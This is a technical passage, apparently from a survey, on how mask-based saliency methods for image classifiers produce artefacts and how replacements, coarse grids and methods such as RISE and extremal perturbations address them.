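Fong and Vedaldi published two examples of mask artefacts, both on photographs that GoogLeNet had classified correctly with high confidence. In both cases the search lowered the probabilities of the five most likely classes together. On a photograph of a cup, the mask developed intricate swirls along the rim. On a photograph of a pole against the sky, the mask left the pole in place and drew sharp, unnatural marks in the sky, and GoogLeNet no longer recognised the image correctly.

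For the cup, Fong and Vedaldi applied colour, noise and blur jointly, but varying the replacement did not prevent the swirls. The area and roughness weights were each a tenth of the later defaults, and the learning rate was ten times higher, which may have made the pattern easier to form. For the pole, however, they list the default weights, exponent and learning rate, with a constant colour as the replacement, so the default roughness weight was not enough to prevent the pattern in the sky.

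The formula for the gain may explain why the sky was a convenient place. If a clear sky differs from the replacement colour, x − r is large throughout the sky, and the mask can produce a high-contrast shape anywhere in it. If the replacement were a blurred copy of the image, x − r would be close to zero there, because blurring barely changes a clear sky, and the same marks would be nearly impossible to make.

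The "tabby cat" mask described earlier is at the opposite extreme, because its changes are too faint to notice. Dabkowski and Gal discuss it in connection with the simplest edit, which multiplies the image by the mask and so fades pixels towards zero. They warn that a mask that is not smooth can add a great deal of evidence of its own, although blanking a large patch this way may sound harmless.

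A few strong marks and a faint pattern over the whole photograph can have the same area penalty, so the objective allows both. Unlike a strong mark, a faint pattern doesn't look suspicious when one views the edited image.

Dabkowski and Gal describe the problem as overfitting, because the search fits the mask to one photograph instead of capturing how the classifier behaves in general. They found that the search needs a large TV penalty to prevent artefacts, and that the resulting masks are blurry and imprecise. Fong and Vedaldi give a related reason to avoid artefacts. An explanation is supposed to describe how the classifier behaves in normal use, when it would almost never receive images altered in this way.

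Later papers still treat unrestricted masks as unreliable. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) repeats Fong and Vedaldi's finding that a mask that can take any value from 0 to 1 at every pixel produces artefacts. *Extremal Contours* (2025) cites the instability of pixel masks as a reason to optimise the outline of a single closed region instead.

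### Unstable masks on brain scans

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn that masks may create artefacts instead of marking important pixels, and illustrate this with Fong and Vedaldi's photograph of the pole. But they also describe a study of brain scans in which masks varied for a different reason, so a strange or unstable mask is not always an artefact of the search.

*Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* (2019) extended the mask search to three-dimensional scans and a network that detects Alzheimer's disease. The inputs were maps of grey matter, the brain tissue that shrinks as the disease progresses. Masking increased the values in these maps, as if restoring lost tissue, to make a patient's scan look like a healthy person's. Replacing part of a map with grey or blur would make little medical sense. The mask showed which regions needed restoring before the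 network changed its answer.

The masks marked very small regions of the brain: the hippocampus and amygdala, which lie deep inside it, and part of the temporal lobe. The researchers considered these regions representative of the disease. But when they trained the same network five times, the average masks for the patients differed between the five versions, although all five performed equally well.

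Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues attribute the differences between the masks to the network, because the mask method had already passed several robustness checks. The differences resemble the instability in the worked example, but the researchers think each training run produced a network that relied on somewhat different regions, and that the masks correctly showed this. Their explanation is plausible for small medical datasets, which the study suggests may contain too few scans for a network to learn stable features.

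The study also optimised a single mask for a whole group of patients. Researchers usually align brain scans so that each region occupies roughly the same place in each. A shared mask has to work on many scans, and a pattern that exploits the gradient of one scan may have no effect on another. This averages out noise across patients, much as a block averages it across pixels. The protection was incomplete, as the study reports that training the group mask became unstable without careful quality checks on the data.

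Retraining a network can't, by itself, measure how reliable an explanation method is. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues make this objection to a comparison by Eitel and Ritter, who trained a model ten times and ranked four methods by how consistent their maps were. A method that always gives the same map would do well in that comparison even if the networks relied on different regions. A cleaner check for artefacts is to keep the network fixed and vary the search for a mask.

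### Folds in the decision boundary

The gain describes how the classifier behaves close to the original image. Sagemüller and Verdier examined its behaviour further away, between a photograph and its reference image. Their method optimises a path, a sequence of masks that starts with the whole photograph and ends with the whole reference. Pixels can't be restored once the path has started to remove them, and the replaced area grows at a constant rate.

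A retaining path scores highly if the average class probability along it is high, and a dissipating path scores highly if that average is low. These are the path versions of preservation and deletion, respectively. A very high score for a retaining path means that the class probability stays high until almost nothing of the photograph is left, and one might hope that the last parts to disappear contain the best evidence.

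Sagemüller and Verdier argue that an edited image can keep its label for new reasons, which this hope assumes cannot happen. A path may lead to a pattern that activates quite different parts of the network and sustains the label while the object disappears. The final masks then show where the pattern was, so false evidence can make preservation misleading as well as deletion.

Sagemüller and Verdier offer a geometric explanation. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per input number, and the decision boundary separates points with different labels. They suggest that this boundary is crumpled, with thin folds reaching far into the neighbouring region. A fold of another class may pass very close to the original photograph, so a dissipating path can reach it with a tiny edit. A retaining path can follow a fold of its own class almost all the way to the reference image. If the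 boundary were smooth, the shortest way to change a label might be to remove the object. The crumpled boundary is an interpretation of how their paths behaved, since nobody can draw the boundary in so many dimensions.

Partial mask values may also change the prediction without hiding the object. Sagemüller and Verdier compare a half-deleted person to a ghost, because a person half-blended into a hallway would look to a human like neither a person nor an empty hallway. A classifier may likewise give the blend an unrelated label. Their algorithm therefore pushes mask values towards 0 or 1 between steps.

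The researchers' main protection is a Gaussian filter that smooths every mask after each step. Strong enough smoothing largely prevented the adversarial behaviour, but they found no way to tell in advance how much was enough, and too much caused other errors. In one photograph of a dog, heavy smoothing pushed the marked region into a corner of the image. The mask still kept enough of the head to preserve the label, but its highest value was in front of the dog's nose. They think a corner position reduces the mask's total variation, because about three quarters of the region's sloping edge then lies outside the image.

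They also optimised two paths together, one retaining and one dissipating, while keeping their masks similar. A single path can exploit one fold, but a pair needs nearly the same mask to preserve the label in one path and destroy it in the other. The pointing game was run on 100 photographs each from PASCAL VOC07 and COCO. On VOC07, single retaining paths with an 8-pixel filter scored 44.0%, far below the 71.4% for always pointing at the centre, while paired paths with a 7-pixel filter scored 72.2%. On COCO, single paths scored 30.2%, pairs 48.3% and the centre 26.5%. The filters differ slightly and the samples are small, but the gap between single and paired paths is large in both collections.

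With little smoothing, many of the paired paths on the COCO photographs had suspiciously high scores, which Sagemüller and Verdier took as a sign of adversarial masks. As in the worked example, the paths that met the objective best were the ones to distrust. The high-scoring group disappeared when the filter reached 5 pixels, and pointing accuracy peaked at 7. They propose increasing the filter size until this group disappears, which needs no human annotation.

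The rule failed in one of their tests. When they optimised a single path so that it preserved the label and its inverse destroyed the label, pointing accuracy fell steadily as the filter grew, because smoothing moved the highest point of the map towards the edge of the image. The rule worked again only after they suppressed the edges of the finished maps, which also prevented the maps from locating objects at the edges.

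## What replaces the removed pixels

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so the pixels a mask removes must be replaced with something. The classifier can use the replacement as evidence for a class. For example, it may treat a plain green patch as grass.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, describe what a neutral replacement would have to do. Let K be the kept pixels and R the removed ones. The classifier's output without R should be the average of its outputs over everything that R might plausibly have contained, given K:

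p(c | K) = average over plausible R of p(c | K, R).

If a mask hides one corner of a photograph of a duck on a lake, the corner could plausibly contain mostly more water, so the classifier's average output over the plausible contents hardly differs from its original output. A grey square is an implausible replacement. Few if any training photographs contained one, so the classifier's response to it is a poor guide to how it treats ordinary images.

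### Grey, noise, blur and other photographs

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen compared four replacements for removed pixels on 1,000 photographs of birds. They outlined each bird with a segmentation network, replaced the pixels inside the outline and ran the classifier Inception-v3 on the result.

| Replacement for the bird | Photographs still labelled correctly |
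|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur clearly hides the least. Agarwal and Nguyen emphasise that generated content left fewer correct labels than blur or grey, but noise left the fewest. Fewer correct labels don't necessarily mean that the bird is better hidden, because a replacement can also destroy the correct label by adding evidence for something else. Some of the remaining correct labels may come from the bird's habitat, which all four replacements leave in place.

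In a deletion search, blur may also fail to remove enough of the evidence for the correct class. Across 2,000 photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, that class kept an average probability of 0.32 even after the whole image was blurred with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. For some photographs, then, no mask can bring the probability down to chance, and the map may spread over the entire image.

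Grey has the opposite problem. In a photograph of a freight car, the probability of the correct label was 0.832. A grey square over part of the car lowered it to 0.391, but greying out the background lowered it to 0.003 with the car still in view. It is more likely that the grey shapes confused the classifier than that the background matters more than the car.

The replacement also limits what a mask can draw, because the gain from deleting a pixel depends on x − r, the difference between the original pixel and its replacement. In a clear sky, a mask can therefore draw marks easily with a constant colour but almost none with blur. Noise allows even more than a constant colour because it varies from pixel to pixel, which lets a mask create fine texture on a blank wall.

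Drawing new noise at every step prevents the search from relying on one noise pattern. But x − r then averages to x minus the mean noise value. If that mean is grey, the first-order gain is the same as for a grey reference, and the search can still exploit it.

| Replacement | Evidence it leaves | Evidence it can add | What a mask can draw with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey or another constant | Outline of the removed region | Colour or shape typical of another class | Sharp edges wherever the photograph differs from the constant |
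| Fixed noise | Outline | Unnatural texture | Sharp edges and fine texture, even in flat areas |
| Random colour or noise, redrawn at each step | Outline | False evidence that varies between steps | Sharp edges, but no pattern that needs one exact colour |
| Blur | Large shapes and colours | Soft patches in a sharp scene | Very little in smooth areas |
| Another photograph | Outline, where the two don't match | Objects and scenery of its own | Anything the contrast between the photographs allows |
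| Generated content | Whatever the surroundings imply | Objects the generator invents | Few fine patterns, if the generator restores small gaps |

Chang and colleagues saw some of these differences when they ran Fong and Vedaldi's search with a weak area penalty. The artefacts were small patches and isolated pixels with blur, and lines that lay away from the object with random colours.

Replacing the removed pixels with part of another photograph is useful when the goal is to study the effect of the added evidence. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) take two photographs that a classifier assigns to different classes. They find a region in each such that pasting the second region over the first pushes the classifier towards the second photograph's class. The result shows which differences separate two species of bird, for example, but not necessarily what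 the original label depended on. Other researchers use randomly chosen photographs as the replacement to test whether a mask can support a false label.

### Generated content

A generative infill network, or inpainter, fills in the removed pixels based on those that remain. This approximates the average over plausible contents, and it should also make fine patterns harder to exploit. If a mask deletes one pixel of blue sky, a good inpainter paints it blue again, so x − r is close to zero and the deletion barely changes the image.

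Chang and colleagues built a mask search called FIDO around this idea. Instead of a fade, each mask value θ is the probability of keeping a pixel. At every step, FIDO draws a batch of on-off masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps, runs the classifier and adjusts θ by gradient descent, using a smooth approximation to the on-off choices. For preservation it minimises

average over masks of λ·(number of kept pixels) − s(e),

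where s is the log-odds of the class, log p − log(1 − p). (The published formulas swap the area terms for deletion and preservation, contrary to the accompanying text.) The search runs for 300 steps, which takes about a minute per image, and the final values of θ form the map.

The masks are on-off because an inpainter requires each pixel to be marked as either missing or present. When Chang and colleagues added the same inpainter to Fong and Vedaldi's search, they had to threshold its partial mask values, and the maps depended heavily on the threshold.

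They compared six replacements on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, using two scores. The first was the share of photographs in which a box around the marked pixels failed to match the annotated object. For the second, Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric, they cropped each photograph to that box, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. This metric is the logarithm of the box's share of the image, counted as at least 0.05, minus the logarithm of the class probability. Lower is better for both scores.

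| Replacement in FIDO | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colour | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder (a simpler inpainter) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual Attention network (the strongest inpainter) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The strongest inpainter gave the best score on the saliency metric and the worst localisation. Chang and colleagues reply that their maps mark a few important pixels and need not fill a hand-drawn box around the whole object. The saliency metric is better evidence, partly because it uses a crop of only original pixels, which gives no direct advantage to maps made with an inpainter. Even the annotated boxes scored only 0.392 on this metric.

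A test on 1,000 photographs separated the effects of FIDO's on-off masks and the inpainter, using a saliency metric on which lower scores are better. Fong and Vedaldi's search with blur scored 1.097, and FIDO with blur scored 0.763. FIDO with the strongest inpainter scored −0.092. Fong and Vedaldi's search with that same inpainter scored 0.535 at the best threshold and 1.426 at the worst, so most of the improvement needed both changes.

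Full-size masks still produced small artefacts outside the objects when the strongest inpainter filled in the removed pixels, so Chang and colleagues optimised a 56×56 grid with a TV penalty instead. They measured artefacts on 1,971 photographs by the share of marked pixels outside the annotated box, and the strongest inpainter had the lowest share. However, this measure also counts context that the classifier really uses as an artefact. In one photograph of a tench, for example, FIDO marked the net around the fish, and Chang and colleagues believe the classifier had used the net.

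They preferred preservation to deletion because deletion produced more artefacts. A search can destroy a label by raising the score of any of the 999 other classes, whereas preservation has to sustain one particular class. Agarwal and Nguyen argue for deletion instead, because preservation requires the inpainter to paint a whole background around a small piece of the object, which its training didn't prepare it for. On 50 bird photographs, it pasted feathers and beaks into the background. When used for deletion, the inpainter had to continue the existing background over the object, and the results looked realistic.

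Both objections are sound, but one concerns what the search can exploit and the other concerns what the inpainter can draw. Agarwal and Nguyen's method beat FIDO, but it used a different search as well as a different objective, so the comparison doesn't show which objective is better.

The table shows the localisation error and deletion score for three existing methods, each modified to use the inpainter and tested on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Better maps score lower on both measures.

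| Method | Error, original fill | Error, generated | Deletion, original fill | Deletion, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding grey square | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME (grey) | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 (blur) | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

FIDO scored 27.9% and 0.164. The inpainter helped every method, though it contributed little to MP2's localisation. Fong and Vedaldi's original search had an error of 29.35%. Changing the search to MP2 reduced it by about five percentage points, while changing the replacement reduced it by less than half a point. The gains in the deletion score are more convincing, because that score is computed by greying out pixels, without the inpainter. Agarwal and Nguyen describe MP2 with the inpainter as the best method on this score, but LIME with the inpainter did better in their own figures.

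The inpainter helps because generated content affects the classifier less than a grey square does. In the sliding-square test, a 53×53 grey square placed outside the object's box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while generated content in the same place changed it by 0.04.

An inpainter can also put back the evidence it was supposed to remove. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) give the example of a dog whose snout is hidden. If a snout is the most likely content, the inpainter may draw a new one, which will make the snout seem unimportant in the map. Nevertheless, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, treats unnatural inputs as a main failure of mask-based methods and generated infill as a constructive answer.

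### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues studied how much of a classifier's response to a masked image comes from the masking itself, an effect they call missingness bias. They compared a ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, which cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. The transformer's later layers process tokens as a set of any size, so one can delete a patch by dropping its token, without filling in replacement pixels.

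Jain and colleagues removed 16×16 patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping the corresponding tokens for the transformer. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the ResNet's new labels were mostly irrelevant to the photograph, while the transformer's were usually related to it. With half of the image gone, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", but the transformer's remained spread over the classes.

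The ResNet's labels changed quickly even when the least important patches were blacked out first, which suggests that the black squares themselves affected the labels, beyond any loss of evidence. Filling the patches with other colours or noise gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and people could still roughly identify some of the fully blurred photographs.

Dropping tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. A transformer with blacked-out patches had much less bias than the ResNet, though more than a transformer with dropped tokens. Training the ResNet on photographs with half their patches blacked out greatly reduced its bias, but this produces a new network, whose explanations may not hold for the old one.

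The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight different replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. For the ResNet, the maps agreed little more than random maps would. They then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. On the ResNet, LIME's ranking changed predictions about as fast as a random ranking did, but on the transformer LIME did clearly better than random.

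Fong and Vedaldi's search did no better on the ResNet. Jain and colleagues ran it with a 14×14 mask and a black reference image, and removing the patches it ranked highest changed predictions no faster than removing random ones. The masks may still have been right, because the test also blacked out patches, and if black squares change the label wherever they fall, even a perfect ranking will do no better than a random one. The original method also used blur by default, which Jain and colleagues found less biased than black. Dropping tokens can't replace the black squares in this search, because gradient descent needs partial mask values and a token is either present or absent.

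### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, a similar way to make a convolutional network ignore regions of an image. The network processes the image and an on-off mask together, and each convolution or pooling layer with a small window works as follows.

1. Set the removed cells to zero.
2. Fill a strip of removed cells next to the kept region, moving outwards one cell at a time. Each cell receives the average of its neighbours that already have values, so a cell between values of 0.6 and 0.8 receives 0.7. The strip is as wide as the layer's window.
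3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Update the mask, keeping every output cell whose window included at least one kept input cell.
5. Pass the output and the new mask to the next layer, which repeats the process.

Near the end, the network averages each feature over the whole image. Layer masking divides by the number of kept cells instead of the total, so hiding most of the image doesn't by itself weaken the features.

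The second step matters most. If the removed cells stay at zero, the boundary acts as a sharp edge and triggers the network's edge detectors. Balasubramanian and Feizi measured ResNet-50's accuracy as they removed more and more of each photograph, then calculated the area under the accuracy curve. Averaged over several ways of dividing the image, the area was 0.388 when black replaced the removed pixels, 0.440 when grey did, 0.450 for layer masking without the strip and 0.560 with it.

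The largest gain came with randomly removed 16×16 patches, where the area was 0.181 for black, 0.240 for grey and 0.577 for layer masking. LIME also improved with layer masking. Removing the 20 patches it ranked highest lowered accuracy to 0.334, compared with 0.609 when LIME had used grey. The test filled the removed patches with grey in both cases.

Grey can still be the better choice for a network trained with grey patches. For a ResNet-50 trained with random grey patches, the area with 16×16 patches was 0.723 for grey and 0.605 for layer masking. The area was also larger for grey with EfficientNet and MobileNet, whose training also included grey patches. How neutral a replacement is therefore depends partly on the classifier.

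Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested whether the outline of a removed object reveals its label, since a black hole shaped like sunglasses looks a lot like sunglasses. They masked each object along its outline, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The scrambled mask is the same size but has no meaningful shape. If accuracy is nearly as high with the original mask as with the scrambled one, the outline is probably helping the classifier. This happened for sunglasses and obelisks when the masked pixels were filled with black or grey, and much less with layer masking.

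The sunglasses make the rest of the photograph look more useful than it is, but a replacement can also make it look less useful. With a black fill, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse.

### Effects on the scores

Deletion and insertion scores also replace pixels, so the same problems can affect the ranking of explanation methods. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how the outline of the removed region enters such a score. With C for the class, M for the outline, e for the edited image and I for the amount of information that two things share,

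I(e; C) = I(C; e | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | e).

The left side is the information about the class in the edited image. The first term on the right is the information from the visible pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the outline, and the third is the part of the outline's information that the edited image doesn't reveal. With a constant grey fill, the outline is fully visible, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the outline's information.

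Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the test replaces the marked pixels with grey. A network trained on the edited images can then answer correctly from the position of the grey area, so the map scores as if it had missed the evidence.

Rong and colleagues measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the outlines, without any pixel values. With the outlines from one gradient-based method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. A network that draws its own masks can likewise learn to encode the label in their outlines.

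Their remedy, ROAD, hides the outline of the removed area. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and solves for all removed pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averages.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. If both tests measure the same quality, the rankings should agree. Their correlation was 0.01 with a constant fill and no retraining, and 0.58 with ROAD. ROAD's rankings also closely matched those from a version of ROAD that trained a new network on the edited images, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for the usual test with retraining.

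Masks leak information most directly when a new network is trained on the edited images, because it can learn to recognize the outlines of the removed regions. The deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues uses the original classifier, which was not trained on edited images. But the sunglasses example shows that an ordinary classifier can respond to outlines too, and the correlation of 0.01 came from tests without retraining.

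Even with better replacements, the top-ranked explanation method can depend on which replacement is used. In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) evaluated explanation methods for images, sound and recordings of brain activity with three replacements: zeros, an extension of ROAD, and values from an adversarial copy of the input. They made the adversarial copy strong enough that replacing the whole input reduced accuracy to about chance. For images, Grad-CAM ranked first with both zeros and the ROAD extension, but SmoothGrad-CAM++ ranked first with the adversarial values. In all five sound and brain-activity settings, the top method with the adversarial values also differed from the top method with either of the other replacements.

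Hsieh and colleagues favour the adversarial values for two reasons. Random maps generally scored closer to zero with these values, as they should, and the two orders of removal agreed best with them in 30 of 48 configurations. For images alone the margin was small, with adversarial values first in five configurations and the ROAD extension first in four. The tests didn't cover transformers. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two orders doesn't prove that a replacement is unbiased.

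A test that replaces pixels with adversarial values may also reward maps that show where the classifier is easy to attack rather than what the prediction depended on. This is because an attack changes pixels in the direction that hurts the classifier's performance most. In the sound and brain-activity settings, the winning methods under adversarial replacement were all versions of the plain or averaged gradient, as expected if the test measured sensitivity to attack.

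Two other recent proposals try to avoid unfamiliar images. According to Hsieh and colleagues, *Reliable evaluation of attribution maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2025) found that insertion and deletion scores suffer from the shift to unnatural inputs, and used adversarial changes instead. *F-Fidelity* (2025) fine-tunes the classifier on randomly masked inputs before testing. This makes the masks familiar but, like any retraining, changes the network being tested.

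## Making the mask coarse or smooth

A better replacement for the masked pixels limits the patterns a mask can create, but only where the photograph already resembles that replacement. Most mask methods therefore also restrict the mask itself so that the search cannot produce fine patterns.

### Coarse grids, blur, roughness penalties and jitter

Enlarging a 28×28 mask eightfold rules out pixel-level noise, but it still allows larger false shapes, such as an oval that suggests a balloon, and a weak fade spread over many cells. If each value is simply copied into an 8×8 square, the mask has sharp edges between squares, which convolutional networks respond to. Bilinear interpolation instead fills the space between grid points with weighted averages, which turns each edge into a gradual transition.

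Blurring the enlarged mask softens its edges further, but it also weakens the deletion of small regions. Suppose the search deletes one 8×8-pixel cell completely and keeps everything around it. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, as in Fong and Vedaldi's method, reduces the deletion at the centre of the cell from 1 to about 0.33. To hide a small object completely, the search therefore has to delete its surroundings as well.

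A TV penalty discourages roughness but doesn't forbid it, and the size of the penalty depends heavily on the exponent β. For example, a full-size mask with a faint checkerboard of 1 and 0.974 has 99,904 pairs of neighbouring pixels, and the two values in each pair differ by 0.026. This is roughly the strength that matched a small adversarial attack in the earlier calculation. With Fong and Vedaldi's roughness weight of 0.01, the penalty is as follows.

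| Exponent β | Penalty for the checkerboard |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.018 |

With β = 1, the checkerboard's smoothness penalty always outweighs its benefit, since a class probability can fall by at most 1. With the default β of 3, the penalty is smaller than that for deleting one isolated cell of the 28×28 grid, because cubing shrinks small differences to almost nothing. The default area penalty adds only 0.065. On a full-size mask, these default penalties would therefore do little to stop a faint pattern. Fong and Vedaldi's masks avoid such patterns because their grid is coarse.

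Jitter of 0 to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically gives 16 alignments of mask and image. If the classifier's gradient moves along with the image, the search adjusts each mask value according to the average gain of 16 neighbouring pixels. In the worked example with independent noise, this would reduce the share of deletions outside the object from 88% to about 48%, the same as with a grid of 4×4 blocks. Jitter does little to prevent shapes much wider than the shift, since moving a large mark in the sky three pixels to the left barely changes its effect.

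### RISE: averaging random masks

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, averages random coarse masks instead of searching for one. For a 224×224 photograph, it works as follows.

1. Draw a 7×7 grid and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid bilinearly to 256×256, so that each cell is 32 pixels wide.
3. Cut out a 224×224 window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction, so that the cell boundaries fall in different places each time.
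4. Multiply the photograph by the mask, which fades the hidden regions to black, and record the class probability.
5. Repeat this for N masks and compute the importance S of each pixel u:

S(u) = Σ f(x·M_i)·M_i(u) / (N·E[M]).

Here M_i(u) is the value of the i-th mask at pixel u, and E[M] is the average mask value, 0.5. Suppose N is 4 and the four masked copies have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. A pixel visible only in the first two copies scores (0.9 + 0.8)/(4 × 0.5) = 0.85, and one visible only in the first and last scores 0.5. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose by experiment.

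They avoid masking pixels independently because of the adversarial effects and the huge number of possible masks mentioned earlier. Independent masks would also rarely hide a whole object. In a 32×32 region, they would keep 50% of the pixels on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, so a dog's face of that size would be about half visible in every masked copy of the image. With a 7×7 grid, the face is clearly visible in some copies and mostly hidden in others.

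Besides its coarse grid, RISE has some protection because it never selects masks for their effect on the classifier, so it cannot optimize toward a harmful pattern. If one mask happens to form such a pattern, the thousands of other masks dilute its effect.

Random masks can find evidence that occurs twice, which a single sliding square misses. Suppose a photograph shows two seals, each visible in half of the masked copies independently of the other, and the classifier gives "seal" a probability of 1 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. Pixels on either seal then score 1, and pixels elsewhere score 0.75. If the classifier needed both seals, the scores would be 0.5 and 0.25. The gap is 0.25 in both cases, so the two maps look identical after rescaling even though the classifiers behave differently. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) similarly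 criticises random and optimised masks for usually reducing the classifier's behaviour to one score per region.

### RISE's results and settings

ResNet50 gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. RISE traced this to a black sheep, which the network had apparently mistaken for a cow. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the network's training data contained few black sheep.

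RISE had the best deletion and insertion scores in the comparison. With ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, and its nearest competitor, LIME, scored 0.122 and 0.694. With VGG16, RISE scored 0.098 and 0.666, and LIME scored 0.101 and 0.617. The deletion gap for VGG16 is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 0.0025 between three runs of RISE. The deletion test also sets removed pixels to zero, as RISE does. LIME used 1,000 samples, while RISE used 4,000 or 8,000. The insertion results are stronger evidence because that test starts from a blurred copy and the margins are wider.

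RISE's maps can be noisy, especially when a photograph contains objects of different sizes. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute this partly to sampling. With 8,000 masks, each pixel's importance is the average class probability over the roughly 4,000 masked copies that show it. If that probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 across copies, the average has a standard error of about 0.005, and smaller differences between pixels can't be distinguished from noise.

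Other papers use different settings. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 6,000 masks on a 6×6 grid and kept each cell with a probability of 0.1, so a typical masked copy showed only three or four cells. *XAI-CLIP* (2026) applied RISE to medical images. Masking the whole image often produced diffuse maps, so it confined the masks to particular organs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for tissue images, warns that random masks may not match real tissue regions and recommends reporting the number, size and stride of the masks.

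A finer grid doesn't reliably improve the maps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested three grids on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial defects. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Grid | ResNet18 with attention | DenseNet121 | Swin-Tiny | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 0.886 | 0.938 | 0.709 | 0.656 |
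| 16×16 | 0.893 | 0.960 | 0.855 | 0.989 |
| 32×32 | 0.839 | 0.939 | 0.795 | 0.914 |

Only the ResNet clearly benefited from the finest grid. The coarse grid was tested on 200 images and the finer ones on only 50, so small differences mean little. The test also didn't vary the number of masks. A finer grid has far more possible patterns to sample, so having too few masks may partly explain the finer grids' poor results.

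### Fixing the area in advance

Fong and colleagues kept the gradient-based search but removed the trade-off between area, smoothness and class probability. Their method, extremal perturbations, considers only sufficiently smooth masks that keep a chosen share *a* of the image and blur the rest. Among these, it looks for the mask that gives the highest class score before the softmax.

Gradient descent cannot easily enforce an exact mask area, because the count of kept pixels jumps whenever a pixel crosses the threshold. Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in the proportions that give the target area. The area loss is the sum of the squared differences.

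Suppose a mask has five values and should keep 40% of them. The target is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). If the mask is (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.8), the sorted list is (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) and the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.10. A uniform mask of 0.4 has the same average but a loss of 1.20. The loss therefore pushes values towards 0 and 1, wherever in the image they lie. The older area penalty didn't do this, because it was the same for fading many pixels slightly as for deleting a few completely.

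The area loss also has a weight, which Fong and colleagues make as large as the computation allows. It starts at 300 and doubles twice during the 1,600 steps of the search. Once the area constraint holds almost exactly, the precise weight has little influence on which mask the search finds. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, this avoids the old method's sensitivity to λ.

### Smooth masks that still reach 1

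Ordinary blurring conflicts with this area target, because a small region that should have a value of 1 ends up well below it. Fong and colleagues therefore use an operation called max-convolution. The search adjusts a coarse mask c, and each pixel of the final mask takes the largest contribution from any point of the coarse one:

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v)·c(v).

The kernel k has height 1 at its centre and falls off with distance, so a coarse value of 1 remains 1 in the final mask. The mask also can't change faster than the kernel, because each contribution k(u − v)·c(v) is a copy of the kernel scaled by at most 1, and taking the maximum of such copies doesn't make the result any steeper. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) prove both properties in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*. The search uses a smooth approximation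 to the maximum because an exact maximum sends a gradient to only one coarse value per pixel.

The paper prints the kernel as exp(max{0, z − 1}²/4), where z is the scaled distance from the centre. This formula has no minus sign, so the kernel would grow from 1 at z = 1 to 2.7 at z = 3. That contradicts the proof, which needs values between 0 and 1, and also the accompanying description of discs that decay smoothly. The conference version has the same misprint. In Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the implementation released with the paper, the kernel is

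k = exp(−2·max{0, z − 0.5}²), where z is the distance in pixels divided by 21.

The code includes the minus sign, and its constants also differ from the printed ones. By default, it runs for 800 steps, and its "jitter" mirrors the image on every other step, with no small shifts.

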